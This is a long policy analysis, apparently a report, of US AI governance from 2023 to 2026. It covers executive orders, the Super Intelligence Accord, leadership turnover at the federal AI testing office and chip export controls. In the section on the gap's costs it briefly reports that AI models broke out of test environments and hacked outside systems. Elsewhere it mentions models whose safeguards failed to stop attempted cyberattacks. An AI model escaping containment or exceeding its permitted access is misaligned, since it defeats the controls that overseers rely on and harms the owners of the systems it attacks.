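OMB replaced both memoranda in April 2025, and in May another order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework for screening synthetic DNA. The 2023 order had also called for a presidential memorandum on AI in national security, which Biden signed in October 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, summarizes its provisions on safety, recruitment and international partnerships in *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Trump signed a directive on the same subject in June 2026, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic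 Directive on AI* (2026).

NIST's technical guides and the government's AI testing office survived the revocation, the office under a new name. The administration later recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework that one of the guides supplements.

### Old and new rules for agencies' own use of AI

The old and new OMB memoranda are unusually easy to compare directly because they cover the same subjects. They govern how federal agencies use AI, for instance in deciding who receives a benefit, and have little to do with how companies build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The comparison below covers M-24-10, the main memorandum of March 2024, and M-25-21, which replaced it in April 2025.

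| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible official | A chief AI officer in each agency | Kept |
| Senior oversight | An AI governance board in large agencies | Kept |
| Openness | A yearly inventory of AI uses | Kept |
| Uses that need extra care | Two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight | Due by 1 December 2024 | Due within 365 days, by 3 April 2026 |
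| Discrimination | Agencies must assess effects on fairness and reduce algorithmic discrimination | No separate requirement |
| Appeals | Human review and a remedy for people harmed | Kept, as remedies or appeals |
| Opting out | A human alternative where practicable | No equivalent |

The new administration kept most of the procedures and removed the clauses it disagreed with politically. The clearest drawback was delay. Agencies that had missed the December 2024 deadline got another sixteen months to put basic safeguards in place, and those that had met it had to reclassify their systems under the new category. This meant redoing some work, but an agency that had already tested a system and assessed its effects could presumably reuse most of the results.

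The two memoranda on purchasing also overlap. Both are meant to protect government data and keep agencies from becoming dependent on a single supplier. The 2025 version, M-25-22, adds a preference for American AI.

Some clauses probably survived because both administrations had reasons to want them. Chief AI officers help agencies adopt AI, which Trump wanted at least as much as Biden did. An order that Trump signed in December 2020 first required the inventories. Biden's officials built on that requirement, and Trump's officials kept it in 2025.

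### The action plan and the order of June 2026

In July 2025, six months after the revocation, the White House published an AI action plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommended actions in it. The plan's stated purpose was to win a race for global dominance in AI, and much of it concerned removing regulations and building infrastructure. The summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* also lists evaluations of AI models, national security assessments and biosecurity, all of which the 2023 order had covered, but the plan did not require companies to report anything.

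By the spring of 2026 the administration was considering something stronger. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. The draft order that emerged in May ruled out compulsory approval. It proposed a voluntary 90-day window for the government to examine powerful models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

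Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled. Fortune (2026) reports that he disliked the text and told journalists he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, adds that he reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day window, without a ceremony. The episode shows how far a policy can move within one administration, although it was not policy churn in the full sense because the text that changed was still a draft.

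The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

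Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the order as the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. The title of a commentary from the think tank CSIS, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, takes the opposite view. Both descriptions are fair, because the order was a large step for an administration that had spent its first year removing AI rules, but it left every developer free to refuse.

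The framework did not become public on schedule, and may not have become public at all. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it. Secrecy protects the details of hacking tests, but if the officials who run the process leave, nobody outside the government and the participating companies can tell their successors how it worked.

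### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Later statements list SpaceX instead of xAI. The accord's name reflects an order issued the same day that told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* points out that existing legal definitions stayed the same.

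The Accord asks each company for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company must monitor what its models can do during training and use, including any ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an independent outside auditor must each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board must receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

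Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty and originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company has to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it has to set minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The auditors' findings have no due date, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had assessed any of its controls.

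The signatories read the document differently from some of its supporters in government. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The document does allow that laws might eventually make sense.

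### Which functions came back

The government has partly regained early knowledge of powerful models. PPC Land argues that the June order shares the underlying logic of the policy Trump abolished, because under both the government should learn about powerful models before the public can use them. The aim is the same, but the means differ considerably. The 2023 order required companies to describe their models and report their own test results, while officials could test the models only under voluntary agreements with the testing office. The June order goes further than that reporting duty in one respect, by offering the government access to the model itself, but only for companies that agree and only for cyber risks.

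The threshold has returned, but it is now based on a model's performance in a test of hacking ability rather than the number of operations used in training. This probably tracks the danger better, since it could cover an efficient model that needed little computing power and would exclude a huge one that is poor at hacking. But notice comes later, because a model cannot be tested until it exists. The benchmark is also classified, so outside researchers cannot check whether officials have set the level sensibly.

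Responsibility has also moved between agencies. The 2023 order put Commerce in charge of the reports and NIST in charge of guidance on testing. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, and NIST has only a consulting role. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, so the move may improve the tests. But experience tends to stay with the office that gained it, and the NSA will benefit from what Commerce learned in 2024 about asking companies for this kind of information only if somebody passes it on.

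CSIS raises a similar concern about the June order's new clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury leads while offices with more cyber expertise advise. The clearinghouse also resembles work under the 2023 order, which required two departments to use AI to find flaws in government software and report what they learned. The June order does not mention those reports. Its drafters may have read them anyway, but the reports could also have been forgotten, as USAID's 1988 study of aid to Afghanistan was.

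The Accord covers some of what the June order leaves out, including biological and chemical threats. But test results go to the company's own board, rather than to the government as they did under the 2023 order. If the new auditors do good work, knowledge about dangerous models will build up inside six companies and the firms they hire, and a future administration may have to start over in asking for it.

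Several functions of the 2023 order have not been restored. Companies no longer have to tell the government about planned training runs, how they protect their model weights or where their largest computing clusters are. These parts of the order depended most on compulsion because companies gain little by volunteering such information.

### What the gap cost

The June order came 498 days after the revocation, so the gap lasted longer than the 2023 order had. Nobody seems to have measured the resulting losses, but the easiest to see is the repeated work. OMB wrote two memoranda twice, agencies sorted their AI systems twice, and in 2026 several departments had to design a new way of examining frontier models when an earlier one had been close to completion. This rework probably took many months of officials' time, which is modest by federal standards.

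The loss of information may matter more. If Commerce had finished its rule, by late 2026 it would have had almost two years of quarterly reports from the leading developers, covering several generations of models. Officials could have used them to see how quickly dangerous abilities were growing and whether companies' precautions kept pace. The testing office's voluntary work provided some of this information, and companies still have their own records, so it isn't permanently lost. But the government can no longer use the 2023 order to require companies to hand it over.

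Any causal link between the revocation and the incidents that preceded the Accord is speculative. Mascellino reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking other systems. The 2023 order would have required companies to report tests of hacking ability, so officials might have worried sooner. But it did not require companies to pass on internal warnings or give anyone the power to stop an unsafe test.

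One argument for the revocation is that Trump won the 2024 election on a Republican platform that promised to repeal the order. He did so on his first day in office. Opponents thought that the order burdened innovation and that Biden had stretched a national defence law to cover ordinary software companies. Biden had also chosen to act by executive order, which any successor could revoke. Without that power, a new president would be bound by a predecessor's judgement on a technology that was changing every few months.

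On this view, the work had to be redone to correct the policy. The 2026 order bases its threshold on tested ability, which is arguably an improvement, and it responds to hacking skills that models did not have in 2023. The complaint about burdens is less convincing for the reporting duty, which affected only the few companies able to train models at that scale and mostly required information they already had. It is more convincing against the 2023 order as a whole, which had a long list of tasks and deadlines.

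The opposing view is that the administration discarded a working start and then needed much of it again. The strongest support for this view is that Trump later signed an order to give the government early access to powerful models and an accord that calls for outside checks on their makers. He could have kept the reports, the most useful part of the 2023 order, and replaced the rest, as OMB did with its memoranda. Instead, he revoked the whole order, including the parts his supporters disliked.

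These views are compatible, since an elected government can legitimately change a policy even when the change wastes work. The case is also clearly more one of churn than of lost memory, because Trump's officials revoked the 2023 order by name, reviewed what it had produced and kept some of it. Better records would not have changed the decision to revoke it, but they might have helped in 2026, when officials had 60 days to build a framework for dealing with the same companies about the same kind of risk.

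## The US government's AI testing office and its directors

The office that tests AI models for the US government has outlived the 2023 order that led to its creation, but its name and leaders have changed. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". It has always been part of NIST.

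The staff examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people hack computers or make biological weapons. They need the developer's permission to test a model unless anyone can download it for free, and they cannot block a model's release. The office also has little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its allocation as $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, because the office also has a $10 million loan to spend over two years. Turnover would probably do a lot of harm to a small, young office that relies on specialists and on companies' goodwill.

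### Who has run the office

Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and added five more senior leaders that April, according to Longterm Wiki. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025, a little over two weeks after Trump took office. NIST's director had left at the start of the year (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*), so neither the institute nor its parent had a permanent head. Kelly wrote that no other federal group could match the institute's expertise in AI. A departing director has reasons to praise her institute, but if Kelly was right, no other agency could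 have taken over its work if it had closed.

It is less clear who ran the office for the next fourteen months. Coverage of the later appointments names no director between Kelly and Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department chose in April 2026. A presentation by NIST (2026) from late March lists Andrew Kane as chief of staff, and he may have handled much of the daily management.

| Head | Dates | How the tenure ended |
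|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly, director | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after the change of government |
| Director not publicly identified | February 2025 to April 2026 | Not applicable |
| Collin Burns, chosen as director | April 2026, for about four days | Forced out, or replaced before completing onboarding (accounts differ) |
| Chris Fall, director | Late April to July 2026 | Resigned; a Commerce official said the appointment was always temporary |
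| Arvind Raman, acting director | Since July 2026 | Still acting in November 2026, while also heading NIST |

Kelly and Fall together held the job for about 15 of the office's first 37 months. Kelly stayed about a year, the length of an American soldier's tour in Vietnam, and Fall about three months, half as long as a typical battalion commander there. The vacancies have been a larger problem than the short tenures. In Vietnam a replacement nearly always arrived, even if an inexperienced one, but a director who leaves the testing office before anyone has chosen a successor can't brief that person before going.

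### Why the 2025 cuts threatened a new office

New federal employees serve a probationary period, typically a year, during which an agency can dismiss them much more easily than established staff. In early 2025 the Trump administration wanted quick cuts across the government, so it started with people on probation. It chose them by hire date, not by how well they worked or how much the government needed their jobs.

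Dismissing probationary employees removes a much larger share of staff from a growing office than from a stable one. An old laboratory that has 40 employees and replaces four of them each year would have only four on probation at any time. An office that has grown from 10 people to 40 within a year would have at least 30. In February 2025 the AI institute was fifteen months old, and anyone it had hired in the past year could still be dismissed this way. Meyer reports that this was true of most of its staff.

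The same applied to the NIST offices that handled subsidies for semiconductor factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022, and to many specialists whom the Biden administration had recruited to other parts of the government. Lawfare notes that the White House had reported hiring 250 AI practitioners by October 2024 and planned to hire many more.

NIST dismissed far fewer people than had expected to lose their jobs. On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, and that the cuts would gut the institute. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar figure but added that officials had not made a final decision. Some employees had already received verbal notice. Lawfare later wrote that Trump had announced plans to dismiss 497 people, although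 the plan had been leaked rather than officially announced.

On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15% of the number in the leaked plan and 2% of NIST's workforce of roughly 3,400. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) and Axios (2025) both report that 42 of the 73 worked on the CHIPS programme. Axios adds that none were technical staff. Neither gives a figure for the AI institute, but at most 31 of the 73 can have worked there, and probably far fewer did, because NIST has many other offices.

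Neither outlet explains why the cut was so much smaller than planned. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's personnel office lacked the authority to order other agencies to fire people. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had also praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing. Either might have limited the cut, although one dismissed employee complained to reporters that NIST seemed to think the court's ruling didn't apply to it.

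Other people probably resigned because they expected to lose their jobs, and AI specialists could easily find better-paid work in industry. The Associated Press mentions departures from the office, but nobody has published a count. The institute may therefore have lost a substantial share of its staff in 2025, but the warnings of a mass loss of expertise relied on the leaked plan for 497 dismissals, most of which had not happened by early March.

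### The new name and the new mandate

In June 2025 Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to impose standards, so the remark reflects the administration's politics more than the office's work.

Slides from NIST (2025) describe the renamed office as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. SSTI's summary of the Commerce Department's announcement lists voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers among the office's first tasks. The office was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", mainly hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also gained a competitive role, which was to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden security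 flaws in foreign systems, and help guard American companies against foreign regulation that the administration considered unnecessary.

The new mandate dropped much of the older, broader idea of AI safety, but the staff's skills remained useful. Testing whether a model can break into a network requires much the same methods whether the purpose is to protect the public or to measure China's progress. A specialist in bias or misinformation would have had much less to do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that observers expected the office to turn from safety to accelerating AI, but it kept testing models.

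The second renaming changed even less. In early December 2026, NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed the office's tasks in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". It did not name a director.

### Burns, Fall and an acting head

Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked him to resign as director in April 2026 after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Transformer writes that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of the White House's dislike of Anthropic.

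The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It reported that the Commerce Department had picked Burns but chose Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. According to an editor's note, an earlier version of the article said Burns would leave the office.

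These accounts differ mainly on whether Burns had become director, but they may describe the same events, since a new employee can spend the first few days completing onboarding. Nobody disputes that the department picked him and replaced him within days. The motive is less certain, because the official statement gives no reason and the Post's explanation came from unnamed sources.

Four days is too short for anyone to learn much about an office, so Burns's removal cannot have caused a significant loss of institutional memory. But the office did lose a prospective leader who knew how two of the main developers worked. If a past job at Anthropic now disqualifies candidates, the government will find it harder to fill the post, because few people outside the leading companies have experience with frontier models.

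Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then worked for nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk. His resignation became public on 20 July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official as saying that the appointment had always been temporary. Commerce's April statement called Fall the next director and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, without indicating that the appointment was temporary. The department gave CyberScoop no details about the circumstances of his resignation.

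Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become director of NIST on 30 June and now took over the testing office as well. He had overseen Fall for three weeks, a longer overlap than either Burns or Fall seems to have had with a predecessor. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November, sixteen weeks later.

### Control from the White House

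On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary model reviews, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account (*White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*), the instruction would apply while the government implemented the order, and White House officials were fighting over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

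Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected later that month. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, so that developers and other researchers could use it. He accepted that the NSA should have a large role but wanted the two agencies to work together.

The pause was not complete. On 17 July NIST released a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that month the office published a joint assessment with its British counterpart. Both concerned Chinese models, so the instruction may have applied mainly to American ones, or officials may have made exceptions. By November the Associated Press had reported that the office had stopped publishing its research, but in early December NIST's news page listed a new draft from the office on testing methods, open for public comment until February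 2027. The restriction therefore seems to have applied to assessments of particular models rather than to everything the office wrote.

The White House had also become more involved in running the office. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

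In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, said that people at the office had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared political staff might alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the office more money and influence.

The arrangement might help the office's experts reach decision-makers, but it is riskier for institutional memory. Many White House staff leave when the president does, while career employees at NIST usually stay. If the three officials move, the office could lose their working knowledge at the next change of government unless they first pass it on to colleagues at NIST.

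### Changes among the White House's AI leads

The office's directors also had to deal with turnover among the White House's AI advisers. David Sacks, the administration's first AI czar, had left that post by June 2026. Four days after Trump signed the June order, Sriram Krishnan, another leading AI adviser, announced that he would leave at the end of the month. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that Krishnan gave no reason.

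For some months it was unclear who was in charge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as an important figure, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to him. Transformer lists several other people the president listened to, including Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

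In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* covers the group Clayton would lead. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group had 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), it has four leaders and no statutory authority. Trump or a later president could therefore abolish it easily.

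Kratsios and Cairncross provided some continuity. Both held their posts in June 2026, when Budd wrote to them, and still held them in October, so they could in principle remember what the administration had already tried. But two of the people most directly responsible for AI also have another large job. Clayton leads on AI while running the intelligence agencies, and Raman runs both the testing office and NIST.

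### What the office could still do

Two people familiar with the office told Transformer in mid-2026 that its tests and research were continuing much as they had under Biden, despite the changes at the top. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was still its head of AI safety. Many people in Washington thought its technical staff were among the best in the government. A director sets priorities and argues for money, but the technical staff probably hold more of the office's tacit knowledge.

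More companies also agreed to work with the office. In early 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help the institute develop guidelines, but Elon Musk's xAI did not. In May 2026 the office announced testing agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation. The agreements may still be in effect, but they are now harder to find for outsiders and perhaps for a future director.

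The office also kept writing down its methods. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, covers how to run automated tests so that others can reproduce them. Another document explains how testers should use statistical models to interpret results. The draft that was open for comment in December 2026 covers "uplift", meaning how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do something. The office also published advice on handling incidents that happen while a company is training or testing a model. These documents cannot replace an experienced tester, but they would give a newcomer more to start from than a list of past scores.

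NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is better evidence of continuity. The office concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it was released in June 2026. Overall it performed about as well as an OpenAI model from December 2025, and its hacking ability matched that of an Anthropic model from February 2026. By these measures, Z.ai was roughly six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

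A chart in the assessment tracks the best American and Chinese models over time. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 91%. To make the chart, the office must have kept comparable results for several generations of models or been able to test the older models again. Either way, it was using earlier experience, even though it had changed its name and lacked a publicly identified director for much of the period.

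The joint work on Kimi K3 is another example. The Chinese company Moonshot released this model in July 2026, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of its hacking abilities the same month. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop and carry out cyberattacks, according to a passage quoted in a letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). The two institutes had an agreement to share research and testing, and they could still use it quickly in the month Fall resigned. Staff in both countries probably already knew whom to call and how to divide the work.

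### What stopped, and whether turnover was the cause

The letter is also the main source for the complaint that leadership changes harmed the office's work. In it, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the committee, told Lutnick in August 2026 that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's 2025 action plan, the office was supposed to study whether these models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views and, where appropriate, publish the results. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover its abilities, safeguards and resistance to attack, but do not mention censorship.

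Khanna presented the missing results as part of the same instability that had led to the directors' departures. He did not explain how one led to the other, and the timing weakens his argument. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, when Fall was still director, so the vacancy after his resignation cannot explain what the assessment left out. Burns's removal came early enough to have had an effect, but no evidence connects it to the omission. The office may have lost interest in the subject, or officials may have told it to stop, but either would be a change of policy rather than a loss of institutional memory.

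Khanna also claimed that the White House had ousted Fall, although Axios and CyberScoop reported only a resignation. If Khanna was right, political pressure might explain both the changes of director and the limits on publishing, and a longer-serving director might not have protected the office's reports.

The explanation for the June instruction to stop publishing is better documented. The Journal linked the instruction to the new order and to the White House dispute over model reviews. Fall had been in the job for about six weeks by then. Fall's inexperience did not cause the instruction, though a director with several years in the job and allies in Congress might have resisted it more effectively.

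The office's lack of influence is harder to blame on turnover. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall was briefed on what it could do and later held technical meetings with the company. Yet Transformer found that the office had only a peripheral role in the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. An established director would probably have known these people better and might have persuaded some of them. But the office's experts already had the relevant knowledge, and nobody was legally required to listen to the office, whoever led it. The long-serving analysts at NATO's headquarters in Kabul had the same problem.

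Kelly's departure and the cuts of 2025 could have caused losses that outsiders would not notice. A specialist might have left before finishing a test, or a company might have become less open after its usual contact resigned. No public account describes such a loss at the office, or describes the office repeating work because its staff no longer knew about the first attempt. The lack of accounts is only weak evidence that neither happened, because the office publishes less than it did and its staff would be the first to notice.

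## US export rules for AI chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive technology, including the chips that companies use to train AI models. Unlike the department's testing office, which continued much of its work as its directors changed, BIS changed its rules repeatedly under the same political leaders. Howard Lutnick became Commerce Secretary in February 2025, Jeffrey Kessler took charge of BIS the next month, and both were still in office in the summer of 2026.

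Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, so export rules affect who can train one. Supporters hope that limiting sales will keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from hostile governments. The effects take years to appear because a buyer has to obtain the chips, install them in a data centre and train a model, and because chips bought before a ban keep working for years after it.

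### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for AI chip exports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips, about 120 countries faced caps, and 18 allies were exempt. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS justified the rule on national security and foreign policy grounds, according to the Federal Register.

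Most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler rule, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The president, the commerce secretary and the head of BIS had all changed since January, so this was churn between two presidencies, like the revocation of the 2023 order on AI.

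BIS did not issue the simpler rule. It sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the old rule was still legally in effect a year after officials had stopped enforcing it.

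Some parts of the Diffusion rule had restated older guidance, and after officials dropped the rule, companies could not tell whether those parts still applied. In a Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the lack of a replacement had created loopholes that may have let advanced chips reach China. She relied on press reports, and if they were right, officials may have discarded some protections by accident.

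### The H20 and the H200

The next changes all took place under Trump. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China to stay within earlier export limits. According to a filing by Nvidia, the government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the chip there, because a Chinese supercomputer might use it. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the requirement also covered a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

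In July 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. Lutnick connected the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The president, the secretary and the head of BIS were the same as in April, and nobody argued that the H20 had become less useful in a supercomputer.

H20 sales barely resumed. Revenue from licensed sales was about $50 million by late October, compared with a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's finance chief told investors that large orders had not come because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China (Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025)).

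A rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms lasted even less time. Kessler championed it in autumn 2025 to stop those firms from buying American technology through subsidiaries. Days later, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets and cited the rule as part of its justification. The administration then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. According to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026, career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, although a person familiar with the bureau disputed this. If the staff were right, BIS had the relevant knowledge, but its leader overruled them.

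In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a chip several times as powerful as the H20. BIS had presumed that it would deny applications to export such chips, but from 15 January 2026 it considered them case by case, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). Exporters must show that American customers will not face delays, and shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of those to the United States. An independent laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. BIS said the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

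Nine months after treating the H20 as a supercomputer risk, the government was willing to consider allowing sales of a much stronger chip to China. But the change had little visible effect on sales. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast sales of $108 billion for the next quarter, still assuming no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

### Eighteen days of controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls from chips to AI models. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

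The government was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Amazon's chief executive had raised this with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the day before, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, and officials thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk and had not required review by other departments (S&P Global (2026)).

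The letter broke with the bureau's precedents. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had issued opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website. Officials may have overlooked them, but could just as easily have departed from them deliberately in what they saw as an emergency.

On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. A source at the company said Anthropic had also blocked the technique that worried officials. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

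The same people imposed and lifted these controls within 18 days. In 2025, BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application. At that pace, a customer who applied on the first day would have waited another six weeks after the licence was no longer needed.

### The rules in force since November 2026

Chinese companies can use AI chips without importing them by renting them in data centres abroad. Nvidia has also faced scrutiny over its ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denied the accusations.

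Bessent then publicly blamed the Commerce Department for months of delay in restricting Megaspeed. In *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, Catalini and Rugaber (2026) also quote him saying that Trump wanted no chips above the H100 to go to China. That is hard to reconcile with the January rule, since the H200 is more powerful than the H100.

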